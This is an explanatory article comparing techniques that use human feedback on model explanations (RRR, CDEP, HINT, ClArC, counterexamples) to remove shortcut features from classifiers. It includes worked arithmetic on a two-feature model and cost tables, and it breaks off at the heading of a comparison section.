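# Which technique for using human feedback on explanations works best? The missing comparative evidence

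## What explanation feedback is, and what is not known about it

Explanation feedback is a person's correction of the reasons a machine learning model gives for a prediction. The more familiar kind of feedback corrects the prediction itself, as when a radiologist changes a chest X-ray classifier's answer from "pneumonia" to "healthy." If the classifier's explanation shows that it relied on a metal marker in the corner of the scan, the radiologist can give explanation feedback by pointing out that the marker has no bearing on pneumonia. Developers can then use that feedback to retrain the model so that it stops relying on the marker.

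Researchers have worked on this since at least 2009, under several names. One is "explanation-based human debugging", from the title of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text). Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Going Beyond XAI*, prefer "explanation-guided learning", which also covers work where people annotated the training data in advance, without seeing any explanation from the model. Many techniques now exist for changing a model with such feedback, but there is much less evidence about which of them to use.

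### The loop, in one example

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts that is a standard test for text classifiers. The model was a support vector machine, a method older than today's neural networks, and its only input was the words in each message. It classified 94.0% of the held-out messages correctly.

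For one message, the words that most influenced the classifier included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. To see how much this mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject from outside the newsgroups. The classifier labeled 57.3% of those pages correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

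Spotting the problem required an explainer, a procedure that produces explanations, because nobody could have spotted it from the 94.0%. The explainer in this experiment, LIME, removes random sets of words from a message, records the classifier's output for each altered copy, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. A word's score is its coefficient in that formula.

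The researchers then recruited workers who were not machine learning experts through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw ten messages, with the ten highest-scoring words in each, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. Ten workers took part in the first round, which produced ten new classifiers. Five more workers then examined the explanations of each one, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250.

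Average accuracy on the web pages rose from round to round, although the workers did not know that the web pages existed. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier used just under 11 minutes of human work. The workers also agreed with each other fairly well. Of the about 200 words they removed, 174 were picked by at least half of the workers.

The system explains its predictions, a person gives feedback on the explanations, and the developers update the model, once or repeatedly. Correcting predictions would hardly have helped here, because the classifier already agreed with nearly all the labels, and more labelled messages from the same newsgroups would have had the same headers.

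### Terms

In most of this research, an explanation is an attribution, which gives each part of the input a score that estimates how much that part influenced the prediction. Together, the scores form an attribution map, which is a list of *L* numbers for a text of *L* words and usually a heat map over the pixels for an image.

People seldom give feedback as graded scores like those in a model's explanation. A rationale is the set of words or image regions that a person marks as the right basis for a prediction. The feedback is usually encoded as a mask, a list of *L* ones and zeros that marks each part as relevant or irrelevant. Gao and colleagues count the mismatch between graded scores and yes-or-no masks among the main technical difficulties of the field. Masks also differ in how much they specify. A worker who strikes out "Posting" hasn't indicated whether "church" deserves a high score,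 whereas a full rationale shows whether each word is relevant.

"Posting" is an example of a shortcut: a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. A network was trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned the objects' positions and not their shapes. Test data from the same conditions as the training data are called in-distribution, and test data from different conditions are called out-of-distribution. Only the out-of-distribution pictures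 exposed the shortcut, just as the web pages did for the newsgroup classifier.

Geirhos and colleagues add that nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended basis, since both rules fitted the data perfectly. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of photographs of water birds and land birds, in which the background is a shortcut if the task is to recognise the bird but good evidence if it is to recognise the habitat. Whether a reason is wrong therefore depends on what someone wants from the model, and explanation feedback is one way to supply that information.

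Much of the later argument depends on the difference between plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people consider the right reasons. Faithfulness (some papers write "fidelity") is how well it reflects what the model actually uses. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not match the model's reasoning.

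Faithfulness also matters at the start of the loop, because if the explainer is unfaithful, people spend their time correcting reasons the model never used. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME for this. On review classifiers that they had restricted to at most ten words per text, LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the classifier used. Those models were simple, so the result may not hold for a large neural network.

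### The gap

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed this kind of work for text in 2021. Their keyword search found 234 candidate papers. They ended with 15 studies, which they sorted by how the feedback changed the model. Some techniques adjust the model's parameters directly. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes one example, EluciDebug, an email sorter that let users raise or lower the weight of a word. Other techniques change the training data and retrain the model, as in the newsgroup experiment. A third group influences the training process, for instance by penalising the model when its attributions conflict with the feedback.

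Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni wrote that many techniques were available, but no study had tested "which technique is more appropriate for which task, domain, or model architecture".

Could a reader get the answer by pooling the 15 studies? A count from their overview of the studies suggests not.

| How the feedback changed the model | Studies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct adjustment of parameters | 4 | naive Bayes (4) |
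| Changes to the training data | 11 | logistic regression (4), naive Bayes (3), BERT or RoBERTa (2), support vector machine (1), fastText and a visual question-answering network (1) |
| Changes to the training process | 4 | naive Bayes (1), convolutional network (1), table question-answering network (1), BERT and RoBERTa (1) |

(The rows add up to 19 because four studies combined two approaches.)

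All four studies that adjusted parameters used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that weighs the evidence of each word separately, so its parameters are already word scores that a person can read. If those studies reported larger gains than the rest, we could not tell from the data whether the technique or the model was the cause. Only two of the 15 studies used BERT or RoBERTa, which are pretrained language models, networks that learn from large amounts of general text before being adapted to a task. Such models already dominated language research in 2021.

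The tasks were just as narrow. Every study used English data, and 13 of the 15 included classifying single texts. Five used 20 Newsgroups, which should make them easier to compare, but the faults in that dataset are unusually obvious. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni repeat other researchers' complaint that simple clean-up, such as deleting punctuation and names, would remove many of the faults in such experiments. A technique that succeeds on 20 Newsgroups may still fail on faults that are rarer or harder to see.

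The studies also differed in who gave the feedback. Seven used participants whom the researchers had selected, three used crowd workers, and one did not report how it recruited participants. The remaining four simulated the feedback with a program. In one of these, Teso and Kersting used a statistical procedure to select 20% of the words as relevant, and the program answered every explanation accordingly, so the simulation left out the boredom and mistakes of real people. The other three planted wrong labels in the training data and used explanations to help find them. The program then corrected the labels, which is not explanation feedback in the sense used here.

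The most serious obstacle to comparing techniques is that most studies compared a model with itself before and after the feedback, or compared several settings of the researchers' own system. The gain from feedback depends heavily on how bad the model was to begin with. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite a 2020 experiment in which feedback brought only minor improvements to a model that was already reasonably good. So if one technique adds ten points to a broken classifier and another adds two points to a decent one, those gains don't show which technique is better.

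Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, also independently found almost no studies that compared approaches, and concluded that practitioners would find it hard to choose. They list two exceptions, each of which varied one factor. One compared two ways of training on highlighted words, and the other compared highlighted words with written explanations.

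Gao and colleagues later ran a much larger comparison, on four image datasets and three text datasets, but in the image part they tested two of the feedback techniques on one network architecture and two on another. On one of the tasks, the two networks differed in accuracy by 4.3 percentage points before any feedback. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026), which studies images of people, starts from the premise that nobody had settled how well these methods detect and reduce bias.

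### What "works best" could mean

The techniques are hard to compare partly because the studies did not all have the same aim. Hartmann and Sonntag distinguish several aims, including efficiency, accuracy on new kinds of data, less bias and better explanations. For someone choosing a technique, these amount to three questions: which one best removes a shortcut, which achieves the most per hour of human effort, and which best corrects the model's reasons.

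The benefit of removing a shortcut shows up in out-of-distribution accuracy, while in-distribution accuracy can be misleading. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version of their newsgroup classifier after removing many of the misleading words by hand. It scored 88.6% on newsgroup messages, 5.4 points below the original, and 69.0% on the web pages, 11.7 points above it. Anyone who ranked the two by in-distribution accuracy would have picked the worse one. A comparison of techniques could go wrong in the same way, because a technique that does nothing to the shortcut keeps its full in-distribution score.

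Human effort also changes the ranking, because the hours spent on explanations could have gone into something else. Hartmann and Sonntag cite a 2007 experiment in which annotators took twice as long to mark rationales as to give labels alone. At that rate, 500 documents with rationales take as long to annotate as 1,000 with plain labels, so the fair comparison is with the 1,000. A few of the 15 studies made such a comparison. Kulesza and colleagues, in 2015, gave people equal time for explanation feedback and for labelling, and Yao and colleagues, in 2021, measured how long each took to reach the same improvement.

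None of the 15 added up the time taken by all three steps of the loop, and the machine's share can be large. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest (a collection of decision trees), and about ten minutes for one from a large image network. Hardware has improved since, but computing time still adds up for a technique that recomputes explanations after every round of feedback.

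Whether the model's reasons are now right is the hardest of the three to measure. Comparing the new attribution maps with the human masks tests only plausibility, and a technique that trains the model to produce maps resembling the masks will tend to pass that test however the model reaches its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot establish faithfulness, since a person who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. This matters in practice, because Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found that techniques which constrain the attributions improved agreement with the masks far more than they improved accuracy once the shortcut was gone.

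A project has to choose between these goals early, because the technique determines what people must be asked for. Outlining the lung on several hundred scans is a different job from striking words off a list, and experts do this work before anyone sees a result. A hospital group that wants its X-ray model to work at a new site needs accuracy on scans from elsewhere, and could tolerate untidy attribution maps. A court that shows judges the reasons behind a risk score cannot tolerate untidy explanations. For that use, Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

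## How each technique turns feedback into a changed model

Feedback on an explanation, such as crossing out the word "Posting" or outlining a lung, doesn't change a model until someone uses it to change the model's parameters. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni distinguished three ways to do this: adjusting the parameters directly, changing the training data or changing the training process. The choice determines what people have to supply, which models the technique works with and how much computing a correction takes.

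### A model with two features

We can work through most of this by hand using a model with two inputs. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. Feature x₁ is valid evidence but equals y only 90% of the time. Feature x₂ is a shortcut that always equals y in the training data but is random at test time. The model computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts +1 if it is positive and −1 if negative. Training uses least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the average squared difference between score and label.

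Three averages over the training data decide the outcome. The product x₁y is +1 in 90% of cases and −1 in the other 10%, so it averages 0.8. The product x₂y averages 1, and x₁x₂ averages 0.8. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero for each weight gives two equations:

w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 0.8

0.8w₁ + w₂ = 1

The solution is w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, so the model copies the shortcut. It scores 100% on the training data and 50% on the test data.

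Accuracy depends only on which weight is larger, as long as neither is negative. When the two features agree, the weights don't affect the prediction, and when they disagree, the prediction follows the feature with the larger weight. Test accuracy is therefore 50% while w₂ exceeds w₁, and 90% once w₁ exceeds w₂.

### Editing the parameters

Setting w₂ to zero by hand ruins this model, because w₁ is already zero and every score becomes zero. The model relied entirely on the shortcut during training, so x₁ never received any weight. Correcting the model requires fitting it again with w₂ held at zero, which gives w₁ = 0.8 and 90% accuracy.

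Users of EluciDebug, the email sorter in which people raised or lowered the weights of words, did not face this problem. Its naive Bayes classifier estimates each word's weight separately, so the other weights are still sound after a user removes one. The method takes almost no computation, but it needs parameters that a person can read, and a neural network has no such parameters for individual words.

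Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, found a place in a neural text classifier where direct editing is still possible. Such a classifier has two parts. The first turns the text into a list of numbers f, its learned features, and the second multiplies those features by a table of weights W, adds a constant b for each class, and converts the results into probabilities p with a function called softmax. FIND inserts a table of switches Q:

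p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each weight by its own switch. All switches start at one. To disable a feature, the developers set its column of Q to zero. They then freeze the first part of the network and retrain the second part on the original training data, the same repair the two-feature model needed.

People can't judge a feature from its numeric value alone, so FIND shows them a word cloud for each feature. The explainer, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards through the network and divides a feature's value among the words that produced it. The cloud displays the phrases that activated the feature most strongly. Ten Mechanical Turk workers said which class, if any, each cloud suited, and the researchers disabled a feature when the majority answer did not match the class W tied it to.

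In their test on the newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism, this removed about 14 of 30 features on average. F1, an accuracy score that balances false alarms against misses, fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on those messages but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages Ribeiro and colleagues collected.

The human effort grows with the number of features and hardly depends on the number of training examples. Thirty clouds, each judged by ten workers, require 300 answers. BERT-base has 768 features before its final layer, which would require 7,680 answers at the same rate. Features that mix a good pattern with a bad one are a harder problem. In a classifier that separated biographies of surgeons from those of nurses, some features responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise", and most workers kept them because surgery is relevant. Disabling the features that the workers rejected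 reduced the gender bias, but the mixed features probably still contributed to it. The bias fell further when a single annotator disabled every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word. Features that each detect one pattern would avoid this problem. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split a language model's internal activity into many narrower features, try to produce them.

The technique also depends on the word clouds accurately showing what the features do. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues got good results with convolutional networks, in which each feature picks out one short phrase from a text. They got weaker results with a recurrent network, which reads the words in sequence, and suspected that its word clouds misrepresented its features.

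### Changing the training data

Ribeiro and colleagues deleted the struck-out words from every message, which in the two-feature model means dropping x₂ and fitting x₁ alone. Deletion suits a feature that is irrelevant everywhere, but not pixels, because the top right corner of an image may hold a hospital tag in one scan and part of a lung in the next.

CAIPI, introduced in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019), collects feedback on one example at a time and uses LIME to generate explanations. In each round, the program picks an unlabelled example that is likely to be informative and shows the user a predicted label with an explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user corrects the label and ignores the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant parts.

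The program then turns each mark into *c* counterexamples, which are copies of the example with the same label and only that marked part altered. If the user marks four words and *c* is 3, the training data grows by 12 examples. After each round, the program retrains the model on the enlarged data.

Teso and Kersting list three ways to alter the part: randomise it, change it to another value, or swap in the value from another training example of the same class. The last option would achieve nothing in the two-feature model, because every example with the same label has the same x₂ and the swap would return an identical copy. It can work only when the shortcut's value varies among examples of the same class.

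Randomising does work, and the arithmetic shows how much of it is needed. Let a share q of the training data consist of counterexamples, in which x₁ and y are as before and x₂ is a coin flip. The two averages that involve x₂ then shrink by the factor r = 1 − q, and the equations become:

w₁ + 0.8r·w₂ = 0.8

0.8r·w₁ + w₂ = r

Their solution is w₁ = 0.8(1 − r²)/(1 − 0.64r²) and w₂ = 0.36r/(1 − 0.64r²). The first weight is larger than the second when 0.8(1 − r²) > 0.36r, or when r is below 0.8. So test accuracy jumps from 50% to 90% when q passes 20%, which is 25 copies for every 100 original examples.

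The amount of human work behind those 25 copies depends on *c*, the number of copies made of each corrected example. People have to correct a quarter of the original data if *c* is 1, but only 5% if *c* is 5. The developer chooses *c*, and raising it takes more computing time but no extra human time.

For a linear classifier, Teso and Kersting also give a geometric reason why the copies work. A support vector machine places its boundary so that the nearest examples of a class all have the same score. Suppose two of these are copies of one example, with x₂ = +1 in one and x₂ = −1 in the other. Equal scores mean w₁x₁ + w₂ = w₁x₁ − w₂, so w₂ must be zero.

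Counterexamples work with any model that can be trained, including random forests and neural networks. They also work with any explainer, because the explainer only helps the user spot the fault. Training on them takes as much computation as ordinary training on a larger dataset.

A technique that can be applied to any model may still have little effect on some of them. Teso and Kersting tried the method on tiny coloured images that fitted two rules equally well, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The counterexamples hardly affected a standard support vector machine. They did steer a version trained to set most weights to exactly zero, because each rule involved only a few features and this version could represent it cleanly.

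### Adding an explanation loss

Training normally minimises a prediction loss, which is large when the model's answers are wrong. The third family of techniques adds a second term, an explanation loss, which is large when the model's reasons are wrong. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, wrote the sum in a general form:

total loss = L_pred(f(x), y) + λ · L_exp(expl(x), feedback)

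Here f(x) is the model's prediction for the input x, y is the correct label, and expl(x) is the model's current explanation. The feedback strength λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes a wrong reason relative to a wrong answer. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula to describe five techniques, which differ in which explainer produces expl(x) and how the loss measures disagreement.

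Some explainers can't be used when the loss depends on the explanation. Training moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, which requires calculating how a slight change in that parameter would change the explanation. LIME treats the model as a closed box, so there is no usable way to calculate this for its explanations. LIME is also slow. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) reports that it took 1.54 seconds on a laptop to explain one small image of a digit. At that speed, explaining 60,000 such images in each of 50 training passes would take about 53 days.

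Ross and colleagues used input gradients instead, which took 0.000045 seconds per image. An input gradient measures how quickly the model's output changes when one part of the input changes slightly. Their technique, Right for the Right Reasons or RRR, penalises the gradient wherever a person has marked the input as irrelevant. For one training example, the explanation loss is:

L_exp = Σᵢ (mᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)²

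The mask value mᵢ is 1 if part i is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. The loss is zero if small changes to the marked parts have no effect on the summed log probabilities. Unmarked parts add nothing to the loss, however large their gradients are.

Ross and colleagues considered also rewarding large gradients on the relevant parts but decided against it. A model that is confident about an example should have small gradients even on the relevant parts, since a slight change should not alter its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the masked parts because people's masks may be imprecise. If a mask covers a little of the digit along with the shortcut, a soft penalty discourages the model from using that part of the digit but still allows it.

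RRR needs masks marking what is irrelevant, but only for some examples. On a toy dataset of coloured images, Ross and colleagues had to mask about 5% of the examples to switch the model from one rule to another. When they included some masked examples in every training batch, 50 (0.2%) were enough. The model has to be differentiable, meaning that small changes to its inputs and parameters change its output smoothly, so RRR works with neural networks but not decision trees. Training also has to compute the gradient of a gradient, which adds considerable computation to each step.

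In the two-feature model, the gradient of the score with respect to x₂ is simply w₂. If the penalty applies to the score instead of the log probabilities, the explanation loss is w₂². The second equation becomes 0.8w₁ + (1 + λ)w₂ = 1, and the solution is:

w₂ = 0.36/(0.36 + λ), w₁ = 0.8λ/(0.36 + λ)

The weight on x₁ overtakes the weight on x₂ when 0.8λ is greater than 0.36, that is, when λ exceeds 0.45.

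### Either technique can win

Both techniques fix the two-feature model completely, and both fail completely if the developer sets them a little too low.

| Correction | w₁ | w₂ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 50% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 90% |
| Counterexamples, q = 15% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 50% |
| Counterexamples, q = 25% | 0.55 | 0.42 | 90% |

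A researcher who compared λ = 0.4 with q = 25% would report that counterexamples outperform the penalty by 40 points, while one who compared λ = 0.5 with q = 15% would report the reverse, by the same margin. Their arithmetic would be correct, but the results wouldn't show which technique is better.

Real networks change more gradually, but the ranking can flip in the same way. Teso and Kersting trained a network on pictures of clothing with a grey patch in one corner, whose shade revealed the label in training but was random at test time. Input-gradient penalties brought test accuracy to 85.3%. Counterexamples reached 82.1% with one copy per image, 85.1% with three and 85.8% with five. Testing only one copy would therefore have put the penalty ahead, even though counterexamples did slightly better with five.

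Held-out data from the training conditions also contain the shortcut, so the usual remedy of tuning each technique on held-out data before comparing them can favor the wrong settings. In the two-feature model, accuracy on such data is 100% when λ is below 0.45 and 90% when it is above, so choosing λ by accuracy would rule out every value that works.

Ross and colleagues recognised this and recommended instead raising λ until the prediction loss and the weighted explanation loss are of similar size. In their experiment, results were best when the two were similar at the start of training, and a factor of ten either way made little difference. The two-feature model is more sensitive to the choice of λ. After fitting, the two terms are equal at λ = 0.36, where w₁ is 0.4 and w₂ is 0.5, but test accuracy is still 50%. Developers can reasonably use the rule to start a search for λ, but not to decide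 when to stop.

The table also shows that a better score on explanations doesn't guarantee better predictions. At λ = 0.4, the penalty has cut the shortcut's weight by more than half, so an attribution map would look much better, but the predictions at test are exactly as bad as before.

### Three other explainers for the same penalty

RRR-G keeps the penalty and replaces input gradients with GradCAM, an explainer for convolutional networks. These networks pass small filters over an image, and their last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse maps that each respond to one kind of pattern. GradCAM computes how strongly each map affects the score of the chosen class, adds the maps up with those strengths as weights, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a heat map G with far fewer cells than the image has pixels. In the version that Friedrich and colleagues tested, the explanation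 loss is:

L_exp = Σᵢ (mᵢ · Gᵢ)²

where G has first been normalised to a standard scale.

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, by Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, introduced the technique with a different formula. It kept the RRR loss but replaced the gradient at the input with the gradient at the last convolutional layer. A cell where the gradient is large but the GradCAM map is zero adds to this loss but not to the later version. Two papers that report results for "RRR with GradCAM" may therefore have trained their networks on different objectives.

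Both versions need the same masks as RRR, but at the coarser resolution. Masks can take little work to make. Schramowski and colleagues worked with images of sugar beet leaves, and their plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason to call a leaf diseased. This gave them a mask for every image in which the leaf could be separated from its background. RRR-G works only with convolutional networks. It takes less computation than RRR because its explanation requires gradients only as far back as the last convolutional layer.

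The "better reasons" in Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, come from influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if someone altered a training example. An input gradient shows whether a change to a pixel would alter the present prediction. An influence function shows whether the same change, made before training, would have altered what the model learned. As Friedrich and colleagues write it, the loss for this technique, RBR, multiplies the two:

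L_exp = Σᵢ (mᵢ · IFᵢ · IGᵢ)²

IFᵢ is a simplified influence score for part i, and IGᵢ is its input gradient. A marked part adds much to the loss only if both are large. The feedback is again a mask of irrelevant parts, and the model has to be differentiable. Influence scores already require second derivatives, and training on them requires differentiating once more. Friedrich and colleagues found that the loss sometimes grew out of control, and they had to cap it.

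Rieger and colleagues avoided gradients of gradients altogether. Their technique is CDEP, which stands for contextual decomposition explanation penalization. Contextual decomposition takes a group S of input parts, such as the pixels of a coloured plaster next to a mole, and follows its contribution forward through the network. At each layer, it splits the output into β, the part due to the group, and γ, everything else. For a layer that only multiplies and adds, the split is exact. For other layers, someone has to write a rule that divides the output between the two. The final β(S) is the group's score, and the loss compares it with a target t(S) that the user sets:

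L_exp = Σ_S |β(S) − t(S)|

The target for the plaster is zero. Because the user names groups and targets, CDEP can express feedback that a mask can't. In one experiment, Rieger and colleagues set the target for each individual pixel to zero, so that only combinations of pixels could count. This discouraged the network from using a digit's colour and pushed it towards using the digit's shape. For the skin images, they used a program to find the plasters instead of asking people to outline them on thousands of images. The program divided each image into regions and picked out those whose colour was far from that of skin.

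The need for layer-by-layer rules limits which models can be used. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which proposes a rival technique, notes that some architectures, such as attention-based networks, may be difficult or impossible to use. Attention-based networks include BERT and nearly all of today's language models.

Without the softmax that Rieger and colleagues apply to the scores, CDEP penalises the absolute value of w₂ in the two-feature model, while RRR penalises its square. The CDEP solution is w₂ = 1 − λ/0.72, and accuracy jumps when λ passes 0.40, compared with 0.45 for RRR. At λ = 0.42, CDEP succeeds and RRR fails, although both penalise the same weight for the same reason. Using the same λ for every technique therefore does not make a comparison fair.

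### Rewarding the right region

All the losses so far penalize the model for relying on parts of the input it should ignore. HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) instead starts from what people consider relevant. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Taking a HINT* for networks that answer questions about photographs. These networks often answer from the question alone, for example saying that bananas are yellow when the ones in the photograph are green.

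HINT's human feedback came from an earlier study, in which people saw a blurred photograph with a question and sharpened parts of it until they could answer. The sharpened parts form a map of what a person needed to see. These maps existed for only about 6% of the question dataset. HINT gives each object in the photograph two scores. The first measures how much of the human map falls inside the object compared with outside, and the second is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the object's features.

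The two scores are on different scales, since the human one lies between 0 and 1 and the gradient has no limit. HINT therefore compares only rankings. It looks for every pair of objects that the network ranks in the opposite order from people, and adds up the gaps between the network's scores for those pairs:

total loss = Σ |α(r′) − α(r)| + λ · L_task

Here α is the network's score for an object, the sum runs over the misranked pairs, and L_task is the ordinary prediction loss. In this formula λ multiplies the prediction loss. Selvaraju and colleagues set λ to 10, which gives the prediction loss ten times the weight of the explanation loss. In the general form, where λ multiplies the explanation loss, the equivalent setting would be 0.1.

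They also tried a simpler method, applying the same ranking loss to the network's attention, the internal weights that set how much each object contributes. As in earlier work, attention moved closer to people's, but the network relied on the question as much as before, because its later layers did not have to use what the attention selected. The gradient also runs through those layers, so a loss on the gradient is harder to satisfy without using the image.

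Friedrich and colleagues tested a simplified HINT on image classifiers. Their loss is the average of (Gᵢ − mᵢ)², where G is the normalised GradCAM map and mᵢ is now 1 for *relevant* parts. They describe it as a reward, in contrast to the penalties of the other techniques. But mᵢ is 0 everywhere else, so by this formula any heat outside the marked region also raises the loss, including heat on the shortcut. The original ranking loss has no such per-pixel term. A result for the simplified version is therefore weak evidence about the original HINT and about rewards in general.

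HINT requires more from people than the penalties do, because they have to know the right reason. A radiologist can reject a hospital tag at a glance but may find it much harder to outline every patch of lung that supports a diagnosis. The original version of HINT works with any differentiable network whose inputs divide into regions, while the GradCAM version needs a convolutional network.

### Correcting a direction inside the network

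Some shortcuts have no outline that a person could mask. If the X-rays from one clinic are slightly brighter than the rest, the shortcut is in every pixel, and a mask would cover the whole lung. With the ClArC (Class Artifact Compensation) family of methods, people give simpler feedback by marking whether each image contains the artefact.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety*, describe three members of the family. All of them begin by choosing a layer of the network and recording its activations a(x), the list of numbers that the layer produces for image x. With t = 1 for images that have the artefact and t = 0 for the others, they compute a concept direction:

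h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

The bars denote averages, so h is, up to scale, the average activation with the artefact minus the average activation without it. Researchers more often train a linear classifier to separate the two groups and use its weights as the direction. Dreyer and colleagues measured how well each method recovered the true change caused by adding an artefact to an image. On one standard network, the difference in averages reached an overall alignment of more than 90%, while the classifiers stayed below 60%.

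The members of the family then use h in different ways, and between them they cover all three points at which feedback can enter:

- P-ClArC edits the finished model. During use, it shifts each image's activations along h to the level that is normal for images without the artefact. It needs no further training.
- A-ClArC changes the training data, but inside the network. During a short extra round of training, it shifts every image's activations to the level that is normal for images *with* the artefact. The artefact then no longer distinguishes one class from another.
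- RR-ClArC adds an explanation loss, (∇ₐf · h)², where ∇ₐf is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. It penalises the model if a small step along h would change its output.

RR-ClArC can also limit the correction to one class. Dreyer and colleagues added a timestamp to photographs of tench, a kind of fish. A network should ignore the timestamp when it identifies fish, but it needs very similar features to recognise a digital clock. A-ClArC and P-ClArC reduced accuracy on clocks and similar classes, but RR-ClArC, applied only to the tench class, did not.

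The family works with any network whose inner layers are accessible. For RR-ClArC, the layers up to the chosen one have to stay frozen, or h would stop pointing at the artefact. An inaccurate direction can also keep the penalty from improving accuracy. In the two-feature model, with the inputs as the layer, x₁ usually changes along with x₂ in the training data, so the formula gives a direction proportional to (0.8, 1) instead of the true (0, 1). The penalty becomes λ(0.8w₁ + w₂)², and the best weights are w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1/(1 + λ). The shortcut's weight shrinks as λ grows, but x₁'s weight stays at zero, so test accuracy is 50% for every value of λ.

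This happens because the artefact and the label coincide perfectly, so they have the same direction. A team using this technique needs some images in which the artefact varies while the label stays the same, such as scans of healthy patients with and without the hospital tag.

### What the corrections cost

Friedrich and colleagues timed six techniques with the same small convolutional network on the same graphics card. They used images of handwritten digits and clothing, both with a grey square in a corner as the shortcut. Each run passed over the training data 50 times. CE stands for counterexamples.

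| Technique | Seconds, digits | Seconds, clothing | λ, digits | λ, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 96 | 95 | – | – |
| CE | 178 | 179 | – | – |
| HINT (simplified) | 286 | 341 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| RRR-G | 291 | 284 | 1 | 1 |
| CDEP | 451 | 445 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| RRR | 492 | 489 | 10 | 100 |
| RBR | 1,009 | 1,205 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Counterexamples doubled the data, which roughly doubled the training time. RRR took about five times as long as ordinary training, and RBR more than ten times.

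These ratios do not hold for other networks. On VGG-16, a much larger convolutional network, Dreyer and colleagues found that RRR added only about 73% to the training time. RR-ClArC added about 20%, and A-ClArC added almost nothing.

Shao and colleagues, who introduced RBR, reported that it considerably reduces the time needed to correct a classifier compared with input gradients. The table seems to contradict this, since RBR was the slowest technique in it. Both can be true if RBR needs fewer passes over the data, but at the speeds in the table, it would need fewer than half as many as RRR to finish sooner.

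The conflicting findings on CDEP's memory use are harder to reconcile. Rieger and colleagues say that CDEP needs only slightly more memory than ordinary training, while gradient penalties more than double the requirement. Friedrich and colleagues found that CDEP needed the most graphics memory of the six. The difference may arise because Rieger and colleagues froze the early layers of a large pretrained network in their skin cancer experiment and trained only the last few, which suits CDEP best. In the same experiment, memory limits forced them to train RRR in small batches and kept them from trying many settings for it. RRR did worse than no correction at all, but it is unclear from that result how much of the failure was due to the technique and how much to the settings.

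The values in the λ columns range from 0.1 to 1,000,000. For HINT, the best value fell by a factor of 10,000 when the pictures changed from digits to clothing, even though the network stayed the same. Friedrich and colleagues found these values by training with many settings and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on test images where the grey square no longer gave away the answer. They point out that a real project may have no such images, and a team without them would have to choose λ some other way.

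## Six techniques on the same image data

The training times and λ values above come from the first broad comparison of these techniques. Friedrich and colleagues ran the same tests on RRR, RRR-G, RBR, CDEP, the simplified HINT and counterexamples (CE), and averaged each result over five training runs. The comparison used small networks and mostly artificial shortcuts, but other researchers have since relied on it to choose which techniques to test against their own.

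### Digits, clothes and skin

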